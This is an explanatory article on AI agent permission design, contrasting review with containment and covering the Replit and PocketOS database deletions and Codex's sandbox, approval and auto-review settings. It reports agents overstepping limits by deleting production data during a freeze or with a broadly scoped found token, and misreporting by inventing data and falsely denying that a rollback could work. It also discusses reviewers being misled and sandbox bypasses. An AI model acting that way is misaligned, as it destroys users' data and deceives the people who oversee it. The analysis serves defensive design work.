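# Should AI agent permission tiers separate human oversight from limits on damage?

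## Oversight and blast radius in agent permissions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, querying databases, sending messages or moving money. It usually takes many steps toward a goal that a person has set. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which actions it may take alone. Many products do this with permission tiers, which are named levels that set what an agent may do and when it must stop for approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computations under three tiers. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", it works freely inside the user's project but asks before riskier writes and before submitting a job. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

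On a ladder like this, the agent asks for permission less often at each step. The amount of damage it could do if nobody stopped it can change with it. People who build and govern agents disagree about whether the two belong on one ladder.

### Tool calls, prompts and sandboxes

A language model only produces output. To act, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as deleting a particular file. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own." Developers can therefore put controls between the request and its execution.

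A permission prompt is one such control. The software holds the request, shows it to the user and runs it only if the user approves. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model checks actions in the user's place. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the interface to developers.

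Approving a command at a permission prompt does not limit what the command can reach once it runs. According to the University of Vermont's help article *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so an approved command can reach protected university data or authentication keys on the same computer. Written rules have a similar gap. In an example from UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, a rule forbids Claude's file-reading tool to open the user's login keys, but a shell command can still print them.

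A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a container, that limits which files and networks a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the boundary in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covers every command the agent starts and the programs those commands start, such as package managers and test runners. If the agent tries to write outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks it, whether or not anyone is watching.

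### The terms

Oversight presence is whether a reviewer, human or automated, must approve an action before it takes effect. A log that someone reads the next morning does not count, and neither does a confirmation that comes after the money has been sent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that such a confirmation "records consent too late".

Catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, measures whether oversight works. It can be low even when oversight is fully in place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which human reviewers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and an automated classifier stopped 89%.

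Blast radius is the most harm an action can do, given what it can reach and how hard the result is to undo. For the same product study, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one customers depend on) is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10.

Reach depends on everything the agent can access at once, so it cannot be judged from one tool alone. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on what else is in the session. If the agent can read private data, reads text written by strangers, and can send messages out, an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation may be enough to make it mail the data to an attacker. Shi and DiFranzo point out that reverting a local file does not retract a software release, so an action counts as undone only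 if its consequence goes away.

Containment means technical limits on blast radius, such as a sandbox, narrow credentials, spending caps or backups the agent cannot alter or delete. A label on a tool does not limit what the tool can do. Under the Model Context Protocol, for example, a dishonest supplier can mark a tool "read-only" even though it deletes files.

The literature often uses two related terms, autonomy and agency. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human involvement, and agency is what it can perceive and change through its tools, data and credentials. High autonomy does not necessarily mean a lack of oversight, because an automated reviewer may check every action without any human involvement.

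### Four combinations

If we simplify oversight to present or absent and containment to tight or loose, we get four kinds of agent, all of them ordinary.

| | Contained | Not contained |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | An agent that edits a test copy of a shop's website, with an editor approving each change | An assistant that drafts wire transfers from a company's main account for a manager to approve |
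| Not reviewed | A monitor that reads server status and can alert the engineer on duty, and has no other access | An email assistant that sends and deletes messages in its owner's mailbox without asking |

It is easy to rank the website agent as safer than the email assistant, but harder to rank the monitor against the wire-transfer assistant. A ladder ordered by how often the agent asks for approval puts the wire-transfer assistant on the most cautious rung and the monitor on the least cautious. Ordering by possible damage reverses them, because a tired manager could approve one bad transfer that empties the account, while the worst the monitor can do by its own actions is wake someone unnecessarily. This holds only if the monitor has no other access. If it could also read customer records and had an open network connection, it would belong in the right-hand column, even if it never changed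 a file.

### Expected harm

A simple formula shows where each control does its work:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × (1 − catch rate) × loss if it goes through

The chance of a harmful action depends on the model, the task and anyone trying to mislead the agent. Harmful actions also happen without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of them includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and one that tried to change the structure of a production database. Review lowers the chance that a harmful action goes through, while containment mainly limits the damage if it does. Blast radius is the most damage an action could do, and most mistakes do less.

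In an invented example, an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of its tasks, and each such action costs $100,000 if nothing stops or limits it.

| Controls | Calculation | Expected harm per task, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 × 1 × 100,000 | 1,000 |
| A reviewer who catches 90% | 0.01 × 0.1 × 100,000 | 100 |
| Containment that holds the loss to 10,000 | 0.01 × 1 × 10,000 | 100 |
| Both | 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 | 10 |

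The reviewer and the containment reduce expected harm equally, but the resulting losses differ in size and number. Over 10,000 tasks, the reviewed agent causes about ten losses of $100,000, and the contained agent about a hundred losses of $10,000. A small firm might survive a hundred $10,000 losses but fail after one $100,000 loss. When either control fails, expected harm rises only for the agent that relies on it. If the reviewer catches 10% of harmful actions instead of 90%, the reviewed agent's expected harm rises from $100 to $900 a task. If the containment leaks and losses return to $100,000, the contained agent's expected harm rises from $100 to $1,000 a task.

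Because the terms multiply, the value of review depends on containment, and vice versa. The reviewer saves 900 dollars a task when the agent is uncontained and 90 when it is contained. So even an organisation that sets review and containment separately has reason to consider both before deciding how much review to pay for.

A weakness of the formula is that reviewers may be better at spotting some harms than others. If half of an agent's harmful actions cost $1,000 and half cost $199,000, the average loss is $100,000. A reviewer who catches all the large losses and none of the small ones stops half of the harmful actions and leaves an average loss of $500 per harmful action. A reviewer who catches only the small ones also stops half, but leaves an average of $99,500. The formula's last term therefore has to be the average loss among actions that get past the reviewer, which can shift when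 review changes.

### Ladders, scores and partial orders

Permission tiers rarely come with probabilities or dollar amounts. They form an ordinal scale, which shows only order. Tier 4 is freer than tier 2 but not twice as free, and sums and products of such numbers have no fixed meaning. For example, two agents might be scored from 1 to 3 on lack of review and on possible damage. The first scores 2 on both, and the second scores 1 on lack of review and 3 on possible damage. Multiplying the scores makes the first agent look worse, at 4 against 3. Changing the top level's number from 3 to 10 keeps the levels in the same order but makes the second agent look worse, at 10 against 4.

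This problem undermines arithmetic but still allows comparisons. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and again for autonomy, then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. Anthropic treats the scores as "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements". Averaging assumes that the steps on the scale are about equal, so small gaps deserve little weight. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while agents sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and 1.7. The traders rank above the reminder senders because they score higher on both, though barely on autonomy. Agents that move metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. They are riskier than the reminder senders but less autonomous,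 so ranking the two requires deciding how much autonomy is equivalent to a point of risk.

A total order ranks every pair of items, while a partial order leaves some pairs unranked, such as the chemicals and the reminders, because ranking them requires a trade-off. A ranked design places every agent or action on a single scale. This imposes a total order and so builds in some trade-off, which may be sensible. A factored design sets or records each risk factor separately and states which combinations it allows, so it can leave such pairs unranked. The expected-harm formula also produces a total order, but anyone can see and dispute the probabilities and losses that went into it. Few organisations are likely to have good figures for all three terms.

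### Three meanings of "independent"

Someone who calls oversight and blast radius "independent" may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a developer can set oversight and limits on damage separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy and agency as "two distinct levers". An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm regulator, distinguishes similarly between an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy. Codex has one setting for the boundary and another for approvals, and a single working product is enough to prove this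 claim.

The evidence is thin, but it mostly counts against a second claim, that how closely people review an agent is uncorrelated in practice with the damage it could do. In the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, risk was mostly low while autonomy varied widely, and few groups of calls were high on both. But a human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are Claude's estimates from one company's traffic, and some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. There are also reasons to expect a link. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes an agent that has permission to run any code on a machine and can do so without its overseer knowing, so the broad permission itself weakens oversight. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding autonomy, privileges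 and scope, and organisations that follow this advice may well raise all of them together. If the factors always rose and fell together, a single ladder of permission tiers would lose very little information.

The third claim, that the controls fail separately, matters most for safety. If a reviewer misses one harmful action in ten and a sandbox fails to contain one in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred if the failures are unrelated, but up to one time in ten if they share a cause. Layering can help. The UT Austin slides note that when a program's own check on file paths fails, the operating system's sandbox is still in place. Shared weak points undo this benefit. *PegasusAI Studio* always makes the agent ask before it writes outside the user's workflow and data directories, because an unprompted write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions. One missed review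 there could loosen the controls on every later action. Shi and DiFranzo raise the same worry about automated reviewers, which may share a model, context or assumptions with the agent they check and so accept its errors. Two settings in one file that the agent can edit are independent in the first sense, but they don't fail separately.

### The dispute

Defenders of a single ladder of permission tiers argue that human review is slow and tiring, so it should go where damage would be worst, and that tying oversight to potential damage is a workable way to send it there. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve" by their impact and reversibility. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also warns that a classification can become so detailed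 that it is hard to maintain. Those who want to separate oversight from limits on damage answer that one level cannot describe an agent that does both trivial and consequential things, which is why Shi and DiFranzo prefer separate rules for each class of action to "a global autonomy level". The practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise weighed scope, risk and task when they granted permissions, and cared whether they could undo an action. Shi and DiFranzo also want more review before an action that is hard to repair, so both sides link oversight to potential damage. They disagree about whether to fix that link inside the name of a tier or set it out where someone can inspect it and change the oversight or the damage limits separately.

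## Replit's agent deletes a production database

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, the community he founded for software entrepreneurs. The agent belonged to Replit, whose website lets people build and publish software in a browser. Lemkin was "vibe coding", meaning he described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. Replit's software did not make the agent wait for that permission or stop it from writing directly to the live data, so Lemkin had no review or containment.

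### What happened

Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts on X and his screenshots of the chat. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on July 20. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable.

Shortly before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs by making up data and reports. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the complaint to July 17, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) dates it to July 18. Lemkin had also declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", during which nobody is supposed to change the software or its data. On July 18 he announced on X that the agent had deleted the whole database during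 the freeze. He may have discovered the loss when he returned to the project, because he wondered in another post whether it had happened since his last session.

The agent's messages said it had deleted records on 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SaaStr's own account gives the same figures. The agent also wrote that its database queries had come back empty and that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a failure generates a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the command.

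The agent wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database and that every version was gone. The Register reports that Lemkin posted on July 19 that "the rollback did work". Fortune describes a manual recovery, but both accounts may refer to Lemkin running the rollback himself. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't give the number of restored records, so it is unclear whether any recent changes were lost.

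Lemkin kept using Replit and tried to impose another freeze on July 20. He said the agent broke it seconds after he posted that such freezes were impossible to enforce.

### Approval, reach and recovery

Lemkin had asked to approve everything. He told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025), and another of his directives read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. These directives and warnings were all text for the model to read, and no other software enforced them.

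An instruction, a review step and a technical limit differ in what happens when the model gets something wrong. If the model disregards an instruction not to run a command, the command runs. If the command needs review, software outside the model holds it until someone approves or rejects it. A technical limit, such as a database account without permission to delete records, makes the command fail even if a reviewer has approved it.

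An instruction can still be worth giving because it may lower the chance of a harmful action in the expected-harm formula. Lemkin's warnings may have prevented other changes that nobody noticed. But an instruction, even one repeated eleven times, does not add a review step, so the catch rate stays at zero and the possible loss is unchanged. Because Lemkin never got the chance to refuse the deletion, the incident provides little evidence about how well people review agents' actions.

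The agent could delete live data because of how Replit stored it. In a blog post that PulseAugur excerpts, the company acknowledged that its apps had until then "used a single database for both development and live customer data". An agent has to change the database often while it builds an app, so the permission it needed for development also let it delete customers' records. Declaring a freeze did not remove that permission. SaaStr admits that it had never expected development and production to share a database.

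The deletion could be undone, but Lemkin did not know it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback covering "any database changes". The guide applied this to the development environment, but the live data was in the same database, which exposed the data and probably also made it recoverable. Masad said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. According to SaaStr, the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery. A backup reduces the loss only if somebody knows to use it, so the person responsible needs a way to check for one without relying on the agent.

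### What Replit changed

Masad announced a set of fixes within days. They change different factors, and none of them makes the agent ask before every command.

| Fix | Factor it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Reach: the agent loses the ability to write to Replit's production database | The agent can still read most live data, and a user can publish a harmful change |
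| Easier restoration | Undo: more of a loss becomes repairable | History runs out after a fixed period |
| A planning-only mode | Reach while the mode is on, and oversight of the plan | The agent can make changes once the user approves the plan |
| Internal documentation for the agent | Undo: the agent is more likely to give correct advice about recovery | The user may still rely on a wrong answer |

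Replit's most direct response to the incident was to separate the development and production databases. At launch, developers had to move database changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's current documentation describes a more automatic process. The agent edits the development database and can usually see live data only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes the app, Replit carries over changes to the database's structure, such as new or deleted columns. It flags any that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of production, and applies them only after the user approves.

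That approval is a real review step, and a mistake there can still destroy live data. For instance, if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the column's data is dropped. The limit on the agent therefore protects against sudden deletions better than against harmful changes made through an ordinary release. It also does little to prevent leaks, since the agent can still read live data.

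The separation has also had gaps. Some apps keep their live data with an outside provider and store the connection details in the project. An agent that can use those details may be able to write to the outside database, because Replit's restriction applies to its own production databases. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy shared one database. Replit shut down those shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost a year after the incident.

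According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now restore the development database to any checkpoint the agent has created, and the production database to a chosen moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. Restoring production does not restore the app's code, so a user who wants both from the same moment has to restore each and publish again.

The planning mode, which Replit (2025) announced on September 5, is harder to classify because it limits what the agent can do while it is on and also adds human oversight. According to Replit's *Plan mode*, the user can discuss the project without the agent modifying code or data, then approve a task list and let the agent build. Approving the list is a loose form of oversight because the user approves a description of the work before seeing the commands that will carry it out. By default, tasks that run in the background also wait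 for the user to review and apply their changes, though the user can switch that off.

SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze, which seems fair, since a freeze has to hold while other work continues. Replit's guide to planning and building moves even further from enforcement by telling users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say explicitly if they do not want the agent to implement it. If only the model's interpretation of that request prevents a change, the user is again relying on an instruction.

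Two months after the incident, Replit also introduced a ladder of four autonomy levels. Replit's *September 19, 2025* (2025) lists them: Low covers only the task list, Medium adds code review, High adds a review of the whole app, and Max allows "completely autonomous planning". The reviews are presumably the agent's own, which would mean that the agent checks more of its work as it becomes more independent. The documentation bans writing to production, with no exception for any level. A user can therefore choose Max without giving the agent the power to delete live records, which is how a factored design is supposed to work.

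The deletion itself is weaker evidence for such a design, because a single ladder with an enforced "ask before everything" level would also have held the command for Lemkin to review. He had no enforced control of either kind, which can happen under a ranked design or a factored one.

### Review without a copy, and a copy without review

Two hypothetical versions of the incident show what each control might have done alone. In the first, the agent keeps its production credentials, but Replit holds every command until Lemkin approves it. In the second, the agent works without approval, but on a copy of the data. Using invented figures, suppose that the agent attempts a destructive command in 1% of sessions, that permanently losing the live database costs $50,000, and that rebuilding a damaged copy costs $500.

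| Set-up | Calculation | Expected harm per session, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Live data, no review, no recovery | 0.01 × 1 × 50,000 | 500 |
| Live data, a reviewer who catches 90% | 0.01 × 0.1 × 50,000 | 50 |
| Live data, a reviewer who catches 13.6% | 0.01 × 0.864 × 50,000 | 432 |
| A copy, no review | 0.01 × 1 × 500 | 5 |

The third row uses the rate at which human reviewers stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. For review alone to do as well as the copy, Lemkin would have had to catch at least 99% of destructive commands, because the ratio of the two losses is 500 to 50,000, or 1%. The smaller the loss from rebuilding the copy, the higher the required catch rate.

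Lemkin might well have met that catch rate on the day of the deletion, because a request to delete every executive's record during a freeze is easy to refuse. But the catch rate depends on what the request shows as well as on who reads it. Lemkin also found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test, a routine check of a small piece of code, without deleting a database, and a request that said only "run the tests" would have looked harmless. SaaStr also reports more than 100 hours spent on the project, and someone who has been approving commands for that long may not read each one.

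A working rollback would have helped much as the copy would. If Lemkin had known about it, and restoring the database had cost him $2,000 in lost time, expected harm would have been $20 a session even without review. The actual incident ended closer to this case than to the permanent loss in the first row, but only because he tried the rollback despite what the agent had told him.

The calculation does not account for the copy's limits. The copy would not have enforced the freeze, because the agent could still have rewritten the code. It also would not have stopped the agent from inventing data and test results, which Lemkin had complained about before the agent deleted anything. If the copy held real customer records, they could leak from it just as they could from the original. The copy is the better single control if the main goal is to keep the live database intact, but preventing any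 change without permission requires a review step or a block on all writing.

The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot get from the copy to the live system. In April 2026, an agent did so at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. It ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) reports that the agent used a token it had found, which had wider access than PocketOS realised. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so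 one request deleted both, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. PocketOS had the separate environment that Lemkin lacked, but the token also worked outside it, and PocketOS lost its backups, whereas Replit's rollback had survived. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, though TechYes reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back.

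## OpenAI Codex: one setting becomes two

Replit limited what its agent could reach only after the agent had deleted live data, whereas OpenAI's Codex command-line tool had both approval prompts and a sandbox when it came out in April 2025. In the first version, one setting controlled both. By July 2025 OpenAI had split that setting into two, and it has since changed both.

### The single dial

A user of the first version chose one of three modes.

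| Mode | What Codex did without asking | What it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest (default) | Read files | Every edit and shell command |
| Auto Edit | Read and edit files | Every shell command |
| Full Auto | Read and edit files, run shell commands | Nothing listed |

In Full Auto, Codex ran each command without network access, in a sandbox limited to the current directory. Switching from Auto Edit to Full Auto therefore both removed review and tightened containment. Codex also warned users who chose Auto Edit or Full Auto in a folder without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

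This was a more careful design than tiers that only reduce how often the agent asks, but users still couldn't choose review and containment separately. No mode suited someone who wanted Codex to look around a project without changing anything or interrupting them. Suggest mode protected the files, but Codex asked about every command, and the mode that stopped the questions, Full Auto, also let it edit.

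### Two settings

In the newer design, the sandbox mode sets what a command can access. "Read-only" lets commands read files but blocks writing and network access. "Workspace-write" also lets them write in the project folder and temporary directories, and "danger-full-access" removes these restrictions.

The approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. Under "untrusted", Codex asked before running any command that was not on a built-in list of harmless ones, such as those that list files. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it. Under "never", it does not ask.

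OpenAI does not appear to have published a reason for splitting the single setting in two. The closest thing to one is in *redesign sandbox config* (2025) by Michael Bolin, a Codex engineer, which introduced the three sandbox modes on June 24, 2025. Bolin wrote that the modes should make sandboxing "easier to reason about", which explains why the sandbox settings became simpler but not why they became separate from approvals. He also listed as unresolved that one part of the code was "still conflating sandbox preferences with approval preferences", so the team evidently saw the two as different. The same day, Bolin's *rename unless-allow-listed to untrusted* (2025) dropped the leftover Auto Edit option because Codex was hardly using it. Two weeks later, *add support for --sandbox flag* (2025) let users choose a sandbox mode directly from the command line. According to the accompanying guide,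 the two options "can be configured independently".

### The grid

Three sandbox modes and three approval policies make nine combinations.

| | Untrusted (until August 2026) | On-request | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reads; asks before other commands | Reads; asks before edits, commands or network use | Reads; cannot do anything else |
| Workspace-write | Edits the project; asks before commands not on the harmless list | Works in the project; asks before leaving it or using the network | Works in the project; cannot leave it |
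| Full access | Can reach everything; asks before commands that might change something | Can reach everything; rarely has a reason to ask | Can reach everything; does not ask |

The 2025 guide suggests read-only with no prompts for an "exploration", where the user lets Codex read anything and wants no interruptions. Like the server monitor in the first section, this agent has no reviewer and can do little damage, but it can still read private files. The sandbox stops a command from sending them anywhere. However, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, connections to outside apps have their own controls, so an attached email tool might still send the files out.

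The recommended Codex settings for folders under version control are workspace-write with on-request. The agent can then edit files and run tests in the project without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the folders that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings stay read-only. An agent that wrecked every working file would therefore leave the saved versions intact, and it could not quietly loosen its own permissions. It could still get around the sandbox by writing a build script that a person or another program later runs outside it.

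With full access and prompts for untrusted commands, Codex was like the wire-transfer assistant. A person saw each consequential command, but nothing limited a command once it was approved. Early versions of Codex came close to this even with a read-only sandbox. According to the 2025 guide, approved commands ran outside the sandbox because approval "implies 'trust'", so one careless approval could do as much damage as it would under full access.

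Full access with no prompts removes both of Codex's own protections. OpenAI generally advises against this combination but suggests it inside a container that provides its own boundary. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on where it runs as well as on the two settings. In a disposable container without credentials it can do little harm, while on a developer's laptop it can reach everything the developer can. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can still steal whatever is inside the container, including Codex's own credentials.

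The old setting covered roughly three of the nine cells. Suggest was close to read-only with untrusted, Auto Edit to workspace-write with untrusted, and Full Auto to workspace-write with never. It had no equivalent for the other six, which include all four cells described above. People disagree about these matches. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* equates Auto Edit with workspace-write and on-request, but Auto Edit required approval for every shell command, while on-request lets most of them run without approval.

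The name "full auto" survived as a shortcut flag, but its meaning changed. In July 2025 it meant workspace-write with the "on-failure" policy, under which Codex asked for approval only after a command had failed in the sandbox. Later, OpenAI defined it as workspace-write with "on-request". By August 2026, when OpenAI was removing the flag, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) described it as workspace-write with no prompts. A script that specified both settings explicitly, instead of using the flag, would not have been affected by these changes in definition.

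### Prompts that depend on the sandbox

The UT Austin slides call the settings "two orthogonal knobs". A user can change either one without changing the other, and the "never" approval setting works with every sandbox mode. But the two settings' effects are less independent, because under "on-request" a prompt appears mainly when an action would cross the sandbox boundary.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to leave it. Without the sandbox, those 720 actions would no longer cross a boundary, so most or all of them would run without an approval request. A user who chooses full access with on-request may think they have kept the approval step when they have disabled most of it.

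The untrusted policy did not have this weakness, because approval depended on the command itself. OpenAI retired it on August 20, 2026. According to Blake Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026), Codex now refuses to start a session that still uses the old setting, and on-request is the usual replacement. Crosley points out that anyone who had paired untrusted with full access, to get "full power, but ask every time", is no longer asked every time. Under full access, Codex still shows some prompts, including those from connected tools and from users' own rules for particular commands, such as a rule to ask before each "git push". A user can also mark a whole project as untrusted, which makes Codex ask before every command that no rule allows. The two settings are still separate in the configuration file, but since August the approval policy has depended more on the sandbox.

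Under on-request, a prompt also lets the agent ask to act outside the sandbox. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks. Half of these actions stay in the project folder and cost $500 each, and half reach outside it and cost $50,000 each. With workspace-write and on-request, nobody reviews the actions inside the folder, so they cost an average of $2.50 per task (0.005 × 500). If a reviewer catches 90% of the actions that reach outside it, the ones missed add $25 per task (0.005 × 0.1 × 50,000). The table also uses a catch rate of 13.6%, the rate for human reviewers in Anthropic's test.

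| Settings | Expected harm per task if the reviewer catches 90% | If the reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace-write, never | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Workspace-write, on-request | $27.50 | $218.50 |
| Full access, untrusted | $25.25 | $218.16 |
| Full access, never | $252.50 | $252.50 |

Turning prompts off inside the sandbox makes the agent safer here, because nobody can approve a harmful action outside it. A ladder ordered by how often the agent asks for approval would rank the sandbox with prompts as the safer setting. If the reviewer is inattentive, a sandbox with on-request approval is hardly better than no sandbox.

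The example makes the untrusted policy look better than it should, because that policy would ask far more often and so probably tire the reviewer faster. The example also leaves out the value of the work. In OpenAI's snapshot, 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox were approved, and most were presumably for useful actions, such as downloading a software package. Under "never", the agent would have had to work without those actions.

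### Who answers the prompt

Codex has a separate setting for who reviews these requests. By default they go to the user, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes sending them to a second Codex agent instead. This reviewer receives the request and a shortened transcript of the session, without the first agent's hidden reasoning, and explains its decision. After a refusal, the first agent has to find a safer method or ask the user. Its turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. If the review itself fails or times out, the action does not run.

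OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent gains no access to new folders or the network, and actions inside the sandbox still go unreviewed. If the approval setting is "never", the reviewer has nothing to review.

In the snapshot Trębacz and colleagues describe, the reviewing agent refused 7 of the 720 requests that a person would otherwise have had to answer. The first agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

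Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to run hostile code or to send out secrets and files. When the planted-instruction tests also included deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%, though the researchers considered most of the extra misses minor. They do not report how many of the same cases people would have stopped, so the tests cannot show whether the reviewer catches more than users would. Anthropic's low figure for human reviewers is not directly comparable, because it comes from a different product and different commands.

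Whether the choice of reviewer counts as a third factor depends on what a scheme is supposed to record. In the expected-harm formula, this choice changes the catch rate but not whether a review takes place or what an unapproved action can reach. It also exists only when the approval policy allows prompts. Giving it the same standing as the other two settings would be odd, but leaving it out loses a lot of information, because "workspace-write, on-request" covers both a setup where a person reads each request and one where a model approves 99% of them.

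The choice of reviewer affects containment too, because the reviewer can allow a command to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

### Dividing the settings further

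The sandbox mode also combined separate controls. In a later change, Bolin wrote that the code behind it "mixes together three separate concerns", including file access and network access. OpenAI responded with permission profiles, which are named sets of rules that cover files and the network separately. A profile can let Codex read a project and contact two named websites but not write anything. It can also make the project writable while hiding the files that hold passwords. OpenAI ships three built-in profiles that reproduce the old modes. It labelled profiles a beta feature in the summer of 2026, and on November 18 it updated its sandbox documentation to explain them, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

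Approvals have become more detailed too. *add Reject approval policy with granular prompt rejection controls* let users refuse some kinds of request automatically while still answering others. Rules can also forbid a particular command, require a prompt for it or allow it. An "allow" rule removes both protections for that command, which then runs outside the sandbox and without a prompt. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Because Python can run almost any program, that rule came close to granting full access.

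More detailed settings do not guarantee that the sandbox will enforce them. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that until version 0.150.0, the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed commands when they could not determine whether a path was permitted. According to Releasebot, the November 18 release fixed bugs that had removed sandbox restrictions from some sessions.

### The case for presets

OpenAI has also been removing combinations. When Dylan Hurd, another engineer on Codex, deprecated the on-failure policy in February 2026, Hurd's note gave the aim as "making fewer sandbox configurations perform much better". Every combination needs testing and explaining, and users who have to understand them all may choose badly or not at all. Even without on-failure and untrusted, three sandbox modes and three choices of who handles prompts (the user, the reviewing agent or nobody) make nine combinations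 before any rules are added.

Most users see a short menu instead. The Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page, *权限*, shows three choices. "Ask for approval" combines the workspace-write sandbox, on-request approval and the user as reviewer. "Auto-review" changes only the reviewer. "Full access" removes both the sandbox and the prompts. The menu again puts the choices on a single scale, from most to least human involvement, but users can look up the settings behind each level.

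The menu's weak point is its last step, from the default to Full access. Trębacz and colleagues write that before Auto-review came out in April 2026, users in practice chose between these two settings, and some switched to Full access because the default's frequent prompts frustrated them. Full access stopped the prompts but also removed the sandbox. Workspace-write with "never" would have stopped the prompts and kept the sandbox, but users had to know to set it up by hand. Auto-review now gives them a less drastic choice.

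Users can reach the bottom right of the grid even more directly from the command line, with a single flag that turns off both protections. *add --dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox* introduced the flag, and OpenAI later nicknamed it "--yolo". The full name is a clear warning, and the flag is convenient for people who run Codex in a container. One user at OpenAI had written a rule that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with "--yolo", so a single standing approval could let Codex start a session with neither control.

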